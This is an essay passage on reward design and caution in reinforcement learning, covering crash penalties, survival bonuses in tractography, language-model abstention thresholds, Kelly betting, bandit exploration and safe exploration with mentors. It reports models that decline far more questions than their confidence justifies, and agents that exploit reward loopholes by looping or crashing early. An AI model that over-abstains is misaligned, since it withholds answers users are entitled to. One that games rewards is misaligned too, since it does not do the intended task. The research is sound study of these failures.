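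If a crash really is 100 times as bad as a safe trip is good, a car with a 2% risk of crashing should stay parked. (If gains compound, a ruinous loss also ends later growth, which is another reason for caution.) But suppose practice in a simulator would reduce the risk to 0.1%. Each trip would then be worth about 0.90, counting a safe trip as 1, but an agent that has learned to park gets no practice. Its choice is correct for its current skill but overcautious in the long run.

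Designers of driving agents have more often made the opposite mistake. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the total reward for staying parked with the total for driving well until a crash halfway to the destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total to the drive that ended in a crash.

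They also calculated how much crash risk each reward function would accept before it preferred staying parked. If p is the probability of completing the trip, the two options are equal when

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where G is the total reward for each outcome. In the example with a penalty of 100, this happens at 100 completed trips per crash. If each trip is 10 km, the reward function accepts a crash about every 1,000 km.

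Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of the teenager's crash rate, and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

A penalty can therefore be large enough to keep a learner from driving but still too small to make it drive safely enough. Suppose the car makes 10 km trips and its owner wants at least a million kilometres between crashes. The penalty for a crash then has to be about 100,000 times the reward for a trip. With that penalty, the car will prefer to stay parked until it crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000, and a beginner may never reach that level.

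Knox and colleagues discuss this as an argument for lenient penalties but reject it, because the true reward function should reflect how bad a crash is, whatever the agent's current skill. They suggest instead starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using a small penalty early in training and gradually raising it to its true value.

In the review, all eight teams that reported how they designed their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the agent drove satisfactorily. This may favour lenient penalties, because a strict one can teach the agent to keep the car parked, but the review doesn't test that explanation.

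Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, as well as outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues offer eight checks for such problems. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and noted that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

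### Costs and bonuses for each step

Designers often give an agent a small penalty for each step so that it doesn't waste time. This can make a bad early ending score higher than finishing the task. Suppose a simulated delivery van loses 1 point per minute and gains 10 for a delivery, while a crash loses it 20 points and ends the episode. If the customer is 50 minutes away, delivering scores 10 − 50 = −40. Crashing in the first minute scores −1 − 20 = −21, so the van gets a higher score by crashing at once. Delivering scores higher only if the customer is less than 31 minutes away.

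The designer can fix this by making the crash penalty larger than the total step penalties the van could avoid by crashing. She can also keep applying the step penalty after a crash until the time limit, so that crashing avoids none of it.

A bonus per step has the reverse effect, because an agent loses all future bonuses when it finishes. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step it continues, or can finish now for a single reward of 10. With discount factor γ, continuing forever is worth 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The agent finishes only if γ is below 0.9, and stalls if it is more far-sighted than that.

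Something similar happens in tractography, which reconstructs the paths of nerve fibres from brain scans. For *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023), Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues trained about 7,400 models on variants of this task. Their agent moves through white matter, where the fibres run, and earns reward at each step for following the direction in the scan and keeping the path smooth. The episode ends when the agent leaves the white matter, even if it has reached grey matter, where a fibre should end.

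The reward for a good step therefore also works as a survival bonus. Théberge and colleagues report that agents may loop back through the white matter to avoid ending the episode. An agent loses some reward while it turns, because it stops following the fibres, but earns more once it follows them in the opposite direction. The agents also tended to avoid the edges of the white matter and so covered less of the real fibre bundles. Théberge and colleagues think this is because a step over the edge ends the episode.

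They tried adding a bonus of 1, 10 or 100 for reaching grey matter. A bonus of 10 increased the share of valid connections on two datasets but reduced coverage. A bonus of 100 made both worse, perhaps because a sudden large reward is hard for the agent's value estimates to predict. A bonus for longer paths gave no consistent benefit, because they already earned more reward.

Most agents produced the most valid connections with a discount factor (γ) between 0.5 and 0.85, much lower than the usual 0.9 to 0.99. Théberge and colleagues suggest that a low γ may prevent looping because the agent loses reward immediately during the turn and gains it only later, when it counts for less. They did not test this separately, and their earlier work suggested that a higher γ was better.

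### When a language model should decline to answer

The arithmetic of the parked car also applies to a language model that can answer a question or say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. A model that is correct with probability p then expects to score

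$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that maximises its score should answer only if its confidence is above t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for an answer with 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The preprint lists the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. The car's crash penalty of 100 follows the same rule, with a threshold of about 0.99.

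If wrong answers carry no penalty, abstaining is never the best choice, because even a wild guess has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They recommend stating in the prompt the confidence level t above which the model should answer, so that the same model can answer more or less readily as the task requires.

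*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a model that can stop reasoning at any token and receive a fixed reward, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, quitting earns more on average when the chance of success is below the fixed reward. Raising that reward therefore makes the model quit more often.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt has often had little effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models of the time on maths, medical and science questions, with stated penalties from 1 to 100. The models almost never abstained, and as the penalty rose, their expected scores soon fell below what they would have earned by always abstaining. In a later test by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if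 they had always abstained.

### Models that abstain too much

Other models abstain far more than the rule justifies. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with the answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it fell by less than one percentage point.

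To estimate how many useful answers the models were withholding, Moon asked each model separately whether its own answer was correct. He converted the responses into probabilities using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the two methods compared like this:

| Who applies the threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers | Average score |
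|---|---|---|---|
| The model, with the "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | 0.525 |
| A separate rule based on the model's estimated confidence | 46% | 71% | 0.592 |

This scoring gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining, which leads to the same best decisions as a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. The models' answers were more accurate when the models decided for themselves whether to answer, but they declined so many questions that they scored barely above the 0.5 they could have earned by never answering.

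The separate rule depends on good confidence estimates. When Moon calibrated the rule on one set of questions and applied it to another, the model sometimes answered too often and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

Larger models can be overcautious too. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, a Google model, answered unless its confidence was below about 39% when no threshold was stated. When given a threshold, it put too little weight on its own confidence and was moderately overcautious.

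Training with penalties can make a model abstain from everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a model that initially answers almost every question and loses points on average. Training makes it less likely to answer, even when it could get the question right. The training signal is proportional to q(1−q), where q is the probability of answering. This factor falls from 0.25 at q = 0.5 to about 0.01 at q = 0.01, by which point the model has almost stopped learning.

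Engineers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but here that pull fades for the same reason. Like the parked car, the model has stopped doing what could earn it reward. It can in theory recover and learn to answer selectively, but only after an extremely long time.

Moon tried to teach the rule to OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, by fine-tuning it on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The fine-tuned model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, and declined about 94% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly and with high estimated confidence. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 to over 93%.

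The same training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5 7B. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, the model scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, although Moon ran that test only once.

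## When gains compound, does caution grow fastest?

An agent that reinvests its gains can lose nearly everything on a bet that is good on average. Suppose a shop can invest in seasonal goods. The money it invests grows by 50% in a good season and shrinks by 40% in a bad one. Good and bad seasons are equally likely, and no season affects the next.

If an agent stakes all its capital every season, its capital grows by 5% a season on average, because the mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But one good and one bad season together multiply its capital by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. An agent with equal numbers of each therefore loses 10% every two seasons, or about 5.1% a season. After 100 seasons, the mean capital is about 131 times the starting amount, and the median is about 0.5% of it.

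The mean is high because a few agents become extremely rich. About one agent in 62,000 gets at least 71 good rounds out of 100, yet these agents account for more than half of the mean. An agent needs at least 56 good rounds to finish ahead, and has a 14% chance of getting them.

A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over time in one long run equals its average across many runs at a single moment. The agent's capital isn't ergodic, so its expected value is a poor guide to what one agent will experience.

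### The stake that grows fastest

Suppose the agent stakes a fraction F of its capital each round and keeps the rest as cash. A good round multiplies its capital by 1 + 0.5F and a bad one by 1 − 0.4F. With equal numbers of each, the growth factor per round is

$$g(F)=\sqrt{(1+0.5F)(1-0.4F)}=\sqrt{1+0.1F-0.2F^2}$$

Typical growth is highest when 0.1 − 0.4F = 0, so the best stake is F = 0.25, or a quarter of the agent's capital. Growth is then about 0.6% a round. It falls to zero at F = 0.5, and any larger stake shrinks the agent's capital in the typical case. Staking nothing also gives zero growth, so caution helps only up to a point.

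The 25% stake is the *Kelly fraction* for this bet. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who gets baseball results early over an unreliable wire and can still bet at even money. Betting everything each time maximises his expected capital, but he is certain to go broke if he keeps doing it indefinitely. If each message is right with probability q, his capital grows fastest when he bets a fraction 2q − 1 of it. When messages are right 60% of the time, that fraction is 20%, and his capital grows by about 2% per bet.

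For a bet that adds a fraction b of the stake with probability p, and otherwise removes a fraction a, the same reasoning gives

$$F=\frac{p}{a}-\frac{1-p}{b}$$

With the seasonal goods, that is 0.5/0.4 − 0.5/0.5 = 0.25.

The Kelly fraction also maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Each round adds either log(1 + 0.5F) or log(1 − 0.4F) to log wealth with equal probability, so the expected addition is half their sum, which equals log g(F). By the law of large numbers, the average addition over many independent rounds is close to this value in almost every run. Kelly used the logarithm for that reason, and said the choice had nothing to do with how the gambler valued his money.

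### Rewarding wealth or its logarithm

If the designer rewards the agent for each coin it gains, an agent that stakes a fraction F of its capital W expects a reward of 0.05FW this round, which is largest when it stakes everything. Changing the discount factor doesn't help. A fully myopic agent already stakes everything, and a far-sighted one has a further reason to do so, because more expected capital now means larger expected gains later.

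A longer horizon does help with some risks. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A short route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot for good. A safe route takes 20 steps. For a single trip, the expected reward is about 89 points on the short route and 80 on the safe one. But if the robot makes the same number of trips either way, the safe route has the higher expected total from about 23 trips on. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore choose correctly if it looks far enough ahead. In the seasonal goods example, it won't choose correctly at any horizon. Baumann and colleagues point out that maximising average reward doesn't change this, because it still takes an expected value.

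The designer can instead reward the change in log wealth:

$$r_t=\log W_{t+1}-\log W_t$$

The agent now stakes 25% whether its discount factor γ is 0 or 0.99, because today's stake doesn't affect the log gains available tomorrow, so even a fully myopic agent follows the policy with the fastest typical growth.

Agents with other rewards choose different stakes. In this table each agent starts with 100 coins, plays 100 rounds, and maximises the expected value of the quantity in the first column.

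| Quantity | Best stake | Typical growth per round | Mean at the end | Median at the end | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 100% | −5.1% | 13,150 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Square root of wealth | 50% | 0 | 1,181 | 100 | 46% |
| Logarithm of wealth | 25% | +0.6% | 346 | 186 | 69% |
| −1/wealth | 12.5% | +0.5% | 186 | 159 | 82% |

In about 96% of runs, the log agent is richer after 100 rounds than the agent that stakes everything, even though it leaves three quarters of its capital idle when a favourable bet is available.

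Even so, betting the Kelly fraction can lead to large losses. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, cites a simulation of 700 bets that each return 1.14 on average for every 1 staked. A Kelly bettor who started with 1,000 finished with a median of 17,269, but failed to finish ahead in 13% of runs and had 18 left in the worst run. Betting half the Kelly fraction reduced the median to 8,043, but also reduced the share of runs that failed to finish ahead to less than 5%.

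Rewarding log wealth also has drawbacks. The agent refuses any bet that could leave it with nothing, however small the chance, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This is an extreme form of the crash penalty that keeps a car parked. If the shop could fail whatever the agent does, every option scores minus infinity, and the agent can't choose between them unless the designer sets a minimum reward.

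The logarithm is also appropriate only when gains compound. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should maximise his expected winnings, and so should a shop owner who takes out the profit after each round and tops the capital back up after a loss. In the long run, staking everything earns her 5% of the capital per round, while staking a quarter earns her 1.25%.

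### Training agents on the bet

In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained agents to choose their stake in this game, using PPO, a standard algorithm, for 100,000 episodes. They then ran each trained policy 100 times, with each run starting from 100 coins and lasting 1,000 rounds.

| Reward in training | Median at the end | Mean at the end |
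|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The agent trained on raw wealth ended in ruin in most runs, though it bet less aggressively than the theory predicts. Its median wealth matched what a constant stake of about 69% would give. Its mean wealth was also lower than the log agent's, even though it had trained to maximise the mean. When the team ran the raw-wealth agent's policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000 because of rare lucky runs that a sample of 100 will usually miss.

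The means in the table are therefore too unreliable for comparing the agents, but the gap between the medians is far too large to be luck. The table doesn't show that the learned transformation is better than the logarithm. Results varied between training runs, and some agents trained on transformed rewards got stuck staking nothing. Staking exactly 25% would give a median of about 50,000, so neither agent had fully learned the best policy.

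The learned transformation is for cases where the designer doesn't know how gains accumulate. The algorithm records a run and estimates v(u), how much the return varies from one step to the next when it stands at u. It then computes

$$h(x)=\int_0^x\frac{1}{\sqrt{v(u)}}\,du$$

and rewards the agent for changes in h. This compresses the scale wherever the swings are large. In the coin game, the swings are proportional to wealth, so v(u) is proportional to u² and h is the logarithm, up to constants. If the swings were the same size at every level of wealth, h would be a straight line and the agent would maximise plain reward.

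The wrong transformation can make an agent overcautious. Researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning often apply an exponential function to the return. When Baumann and colleagues trained agents with a risk-averse version of it, the agents consistently learned to stake nothing. They kept their 100 coins, which was better than ruin, but their wealth never grew.

The team also tested the learned transformation on two standard control tasks, changing the equipment after training. In the first, an agent balances a pole on a cart. It trained on 100-step episodes, then faced 200-step episodes with a pole twice as long. The transformation improved the result slightly. In the second, a robot arm reaches for a target, and the test lengthened one link by 50%. The agent with the transformation still performed well, while the standard agent scored close to the minimum. Each method had only five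 training runs, and neither task involves compounding wealth, so these results are better evidence about robustness than about growth.

By 2026, Baumann and colleagues had described two other approaches. One adds to the usual objective an estimate of the agent's growth over a sliding window of recent steps. The other repeats the same bet many times within each training episode, so the agent learns from the compounded result. Both improved on standard training in the coin game, but all three methods have so far run only in simple environments.

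### Is growth the right aim?

Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory thinks the coin game exposes a mistake at the foundation of economics. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he objects that an expected value averages over copies of the decision-maker in parallel universes, whose winnings he can't collect. Peters argues that a person lives through only one sequence of outcomes, so he should care how fast his wealth grows along it. Under this approach, which Peters calls *ergodicity economics*, a person should maximise expected log wealth when gains multiply and expected wealth when they add up.

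Economists arrived at the logarithm much earlier through expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a utility, its worth to the person, and recommends the choice with the highest expected utility. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm as the utility of wealth. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* accepts that the growth rule is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's. The disagreement is over whether the logarithm describes one person's taste for risk or is what anyone facing compounding gains should maximise.

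The economist Paul Samuelson rejected the second view. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011; first published in 1971), he accepted that the Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to end up richer in a long sequence, but denied that this makes the Kelly fraction best for everyone, even approximately.

The square-root agent in the table above shows why. Its best stake is 50% whether it plays one round or a thousand. Staking 50% instead of 25% raises its expected square root of wealth by 17% after 100 rounds and makes it 4.7 times as high after 1,000. Playing longer makes the Kelly fraction a worse choice by this agent's standard, although the Kelly bettor almost always ends up richer. Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting in practice, agrees that Samuelson is right about the theory.

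Peters and Alexander Adamou go further in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), claiming that anyone who maximises expected utility is certain to lose actual utility over time unless the utility function matches the way wealth grows. For this coin, the claim is true of the agent that stakes everything but not of the −1/wealth agent, which stakes 12.5% and grows by about 0.5% a round. That agent's growth is a quarter lower than the Kelly bettor's, but its wealth swings less and its utility almost surely rises.

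Experiments can test whether people's attitudes to risk depend on how gains accumulate, though they can't settle what anyone should maximise. Neuroscientists in Copenhagen gave each participant about $150 and 312 choices between bets for fixed sums, then did the same with bets for fixed percentages of their wealth. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that people's choices fitted a nearly linear utility in the first case and a nearly logarithmic one in the second, as ergodicity economics predicts. In *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticised Peters's case, including this experiment.

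In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) criticizes the approach for producing few testable predictions. He considers someone who earns, spends and invests over three periods of life, asks what the person should do under this approach, and finds no answer. The label "pseudoscience" seems too strong, since researchers have tested at least one of the theory's predictions. But a shop owner who wants income while her capital grows has the same problem as Toda's investor, because a rule for growing capital doesn't determine how much of it she should take out.

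### One round, many shops and an owner neutral to risk

The growth argument depends on having many rounds. After one round, an agent that stakes everything has a 50% chance of being ahead of one that stakes 25%. That chance falls to 38% after ten rounds and 4% after 100. An agent rewarded for log wealth stakes 25% in all three cases, but with a single round, the only justification for doing so is a preference for avoiding losses. Kelly acknowledged that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune.

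Many copies of the agent can make the expected value achievable, provided they share their money. Suppose several shops face independent seasons, each stakes everything, and they divide the total equally after every round. Their typical growth is then:

| Shops sharing their capital | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% |
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% |
| 10 | +4.0% |
| Very many | close to +5% |

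Peters allows for this when he says that an expected value corresponds to pooling and sharing in a large collective. An owner of many such shops would lose by rewarding each one for the logarithm of its own wealth, because each would then stake 25%, and the whole group could grow by at most 1.25% a round. But sharing doesn't help if one recession hits every shop at once. Adding up the shops' capital only at the end isn't enough either, because over 1,000 rounds the mean depends on outcomes so rare that even a million separate shops would almost certainly produce none of them.

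Finally, suppose the owner has one shop and is neutral to risk, so she values every extra coin equally, however rich she is. By her standard the log agent is overcautious, because it averages 346 coins after 100 rounds, while staking everything averages 13,150. Peters can point out that she will probably end up with almost nothing, but the mean already accounts for that probability. Samuelson's reply holds here, because her preference is consistent and no fact about growth refutes it. Few owners would keep this preference for long, though, since over 1,000 rounds staking everything leaves the owner ahead only about once in 7,000 times.

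An owner who wants the highest mean can't rely on training to achieve it. Staking everything for 1,000 rounds has a mean of about 10²³ coins, but nearly all of that comes from runs too rare to appear in 100,000 training episodes. She would do better to calculate the stake herself than to have an agent learn it.

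## How much reward should an agent give up in order to learn?

An agent that doesn't know how rewarding its options are has to give up some reward to find out. Suppose a shop has room to display one lamp at a time. The old lamp earns 0.6 coins a day. A new lamp is equally likely to earn 0.9 or 0.1 coins every day, and displaying it for one day shows which.

On its first day the new lamp earns 0.5 on average, so trying it costs 0.1. Half the time the trial succeeds, and the agent earns an extra 0.3 on every later day. Otherwise it goes back to the old lamp. The trial therefore pays if

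$$0.5\times 0.3\times\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}>0.1$$

which is true when γ is above 0.4. At γ = 0.9 the agent expects to gain 1.35 coins for its 0.1. At γ = 0.3 it never tries the new lamp, which costs it 0.15 coins a day on average, and nothing it sees afterwards can reveal the mistake.

The discount factor therefore determines how much immediate reward an agent should give up for information, as well as for investment. A deadline also affects this amount. Without discounting, the trial is worth running if even one day remains after it, but never on the last day. An agent trained on 30-day episodes has no reason to experiment on day 30, even if the owner could use the result on day 31.

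### The Gittins index

If the old lamp earned enough more, trying the new one would no longer be worthwhile. The old lamp's daily takings at which the agent is indifferent between keeping it and trying the new one are the new lamp's *Gittins index*, named after the statistician John Gittins. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) states the rule that the agent should experiment if the index is above the sure payoff and not if it is below.

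| γ | Gittins index of the new lamp |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 |

A fully myopic agent values the new lamp at its average, 0.5. A very patient one values it at almost 0.9, because it can drop a bad lamp after a day and keep a good one for ever.

*A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) gives the general formula. If s is what the agent currently knows about an option, the index is

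$$\nu(s)=\sup_{\tau}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}$$

Here τ is a rule for when to stop using the option, and the index uses the best such rule. The numerator is the expected discounted reward until the agent stops, and the denominator is the expected discounted time until then. For the new lamp, the best rule is to stop after one day if the lamp earns 0.1 and otherwise never to stop.

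The index is most useful when an agent must choose among many uncertain options, a problem known as the *multi-armed bandit* after slot machines. Gittins showed that an agent maximises its expected discounted reward by always choosing the option with the highest index. Because each option's index is calculated separately, ten lamps require only ten calculations. A planner that considered the lamps together, with 20 possible states of knowledge about each, would face about 10 trillion combinations.

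The result holds only if the horizon is endless, γ is constant, the agent uses one option at a time, and unused options don't change. A real shop can easily break these conditions, for example if demand for the lamps changes with the season or the shop closes on a fixed date.

### Counting the cost as regret

Many researchers measure the cost of learning without a discount. An agent's *regret* after T steps is the reward it would expect from always using the best option, minus the reward it expects to earn:

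$$R_T=T\mu^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]$$

Here μ* is the best option's average reward. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) traces the idea to a 1952 paper by Herbert Robbins. An agent that never tries the new lamp has an expected regret of 0.15T, while one that tries it on the first day loses at most 0.5 coins, however long it runs.

Usually one trial isn't enough. Suppose one lamp sells to 60% of the visitors who see it and another to 50%, and the agent knows neither figure. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved a lower limit on regret for any method that does well whichever lamp is better. Over a long run, it must show the worse lamp to at least about

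$$\frac{\ln T}{D}$$

visitors, where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much evidence each showing gives that this lamp isn't the better one. For these two lamps D is about 0.02, so the agent needs about 450 showings in 10,000 visits and 680 in a million. Each showing costs 0.1 sales on average, so the regret is about 45 sales in the first case and 68 in the second. The necessary cost of learning grows only with the logarithm of T, so the share of visits the agent spends on the worse lamp shrinks towards zero.

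A simple agent that shows a random lamp to 5% of visitors, and the best seller so far to the rest, does much worse. Over a million visits it loses at least 2,500 sales, because it keeps experimenting at the same rate even after it has found the lamp that sells best.

*Optimistic* methods explore an option more when they know less about it. A common version, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each option the score

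$$\text{average reward so far}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where t is the number of steps so far and n is how often the agent has used that option. Suppose the agent has shown the old lamp to 950 visitors and sold it to 60% of them, and the new one to 50 visitors and sold it to half. The old lamp scores 0.72 and the new one 1.03, so the next visitor sees the new one. If the new lamp is good, the agent gains by showing it. If it is bad, more showings shrink the bonus and the agent returns to the old one. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) notes that optimistic methods can also efficiently approximate the Gittins policy.

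*Posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment, draws a hypothesis at random according to those probabilities, and acts as if it were true. The chance that it tries an option is therefore about equal to the probability it assigns to that option being best, so it tries the option less as evidence against it grows.

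Neither method uses γ in these standard forms. With the first pair of lamps, a Thompson agent has a 50% chance each day of trying the new one until it has done so once, even on the shop's last day. Both methods can therefore give up too much reward for information when little time is left to use it.

### When a mistake is permanent

Suppose now that the new lamp earns 0.9 a day if it is safe, but has a probability q of burning down the shop on its first day. The agent compares

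$$\frac{(1-q)\times 0.9}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{with}\quad\frac{0.6}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor 1/(1−γ) cancels, so the trial is worthwhile only if q is below a third, whatever the value of γ. Patience made the first experiment more attractive because the agent could go back to the old lamp. Here, patience increases the gain from a good lamp and the loss from a fire by the same factor.

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption and studied agents with a very strong guarantee, *asymptotic optimality*. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent eventually does as well as is possible from its current position. The guarantee doesn't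 account for what the agent has already lost, so even an agent stuck in a trap meets it, because nothing it could do from there would be better.

To keep this guarantee, the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it has put its hand in a fire ten times and decides never to do so again. Some possible environment matches everything it has seen so far but gives the highest possible reward for ever after an eleventh attempt. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent must eventually try an eleventh time, and then a twelfth for the same reason.

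If a course of action has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and at most a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. With endless attempts, the chance is zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops having such opportunities, a condition Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They prove that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

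The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the result held even without this assumption for every asymptotically optimal agent then known.

A chess program that has no way to destroy itself counts as "incapacitated" here, even if it plays perfectly well. Cohen and colleagues argue that the word fits an advanced agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself, because even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-harm. The theorem also does not specify when the destruction happens, so it could come long after anyone has stopped using the agent.

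The simplest option is to give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with γ = 0.9 that can take a certain reward of 0.5 at each step or try an action that gives no reward until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the action will never give a reward. Trying it once at the start raises the agent's expected discounted average from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, that belief rises to 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will never find out. Stopping was still right by the agent's own objective, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in a dangerous world.

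### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also propose Mentee, an agent that leaves the exploring to a mentor. At each step, it either takes the action it believes is best or lets the mentor choose and watches. The more it expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose.

Mentee has two proven long-run properties: its reward comes to match or exceed what the mentor would earn, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. The second holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty. If it kept expecting to learn a fixed amount from the mentor, it would eventually learn more than there was to know. The first then follows, because once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict how the mentor's way of acting would turn out and would notice if its own plan did worse.

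In exchange for this safety, Mentee gives up any guarantee of finding a better strategy than the mentor's. It also uses the mentor's time and needs a mentor who avoids disasters. Even then, only its exploration is safe, so it can still fall into a trap when it takes the action it wrongly believes is best.

The team tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid where some cells gave rewards of 1 and others were traps that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. A mentor that moves at random isn't hard to beat, so the comparison with the other agents is more informative. It shows the value of a mentor who already knows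 where the dangers are.

### Language models that settle too early

Language models have tended to explore too little, even when mistakes do little harm. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems in which the models chose among coloured buttons for 50 steps. With ten buttons, the model with 2 billion parameters tried 40% of them on average, and the models with 9 and 27 billion tried 65%. With 20 buttons, the larger models tried only 45%. They mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten steps and kept pressing the best one they had found.

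The smallest model also copied frequent actions regardless of their reward. When its history contained many repetitions of one action, it chose that action 96% of the time. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy.

Knowing a good method did not solve this problem. The team asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and then act on them. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the best-scoring button among those it had already tried 58% of the time.

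Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller models on the rewards from these games. This raised the share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried by about 12 percentage points. Adding a reward of 1 the first time the model tried each button raised the share from 50% to 70% and reduced regret further. However, this bonus is the same at every step, even the last, when the agent can no longer use what it learns.

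Making the models try every button at the start improved results most. The 27-billion-parameter model then came close to UCB's performance, so its main weakness was gathering information rather than using it. These models are small by current standards. Fifty steps is also too short a test with 20 buttons, and some models even had lower regret than UCB in that setting.

### Training that uses up variety

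Training can also reduce exploration. For maths and coding, engineers often use *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The model explores by sampling several different answers to each problem. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how this variety changes during training.

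They used *entropy*, H, which is the average of −log p over the tokens a model writes, where p is the probability the model gave each token. The quantity $e^H$ is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It is 1 when the model is certain and 2 when it is choosing evenly between two tokens.

Across 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, entropy fell towards zero while accuracy rose and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy R closely followed

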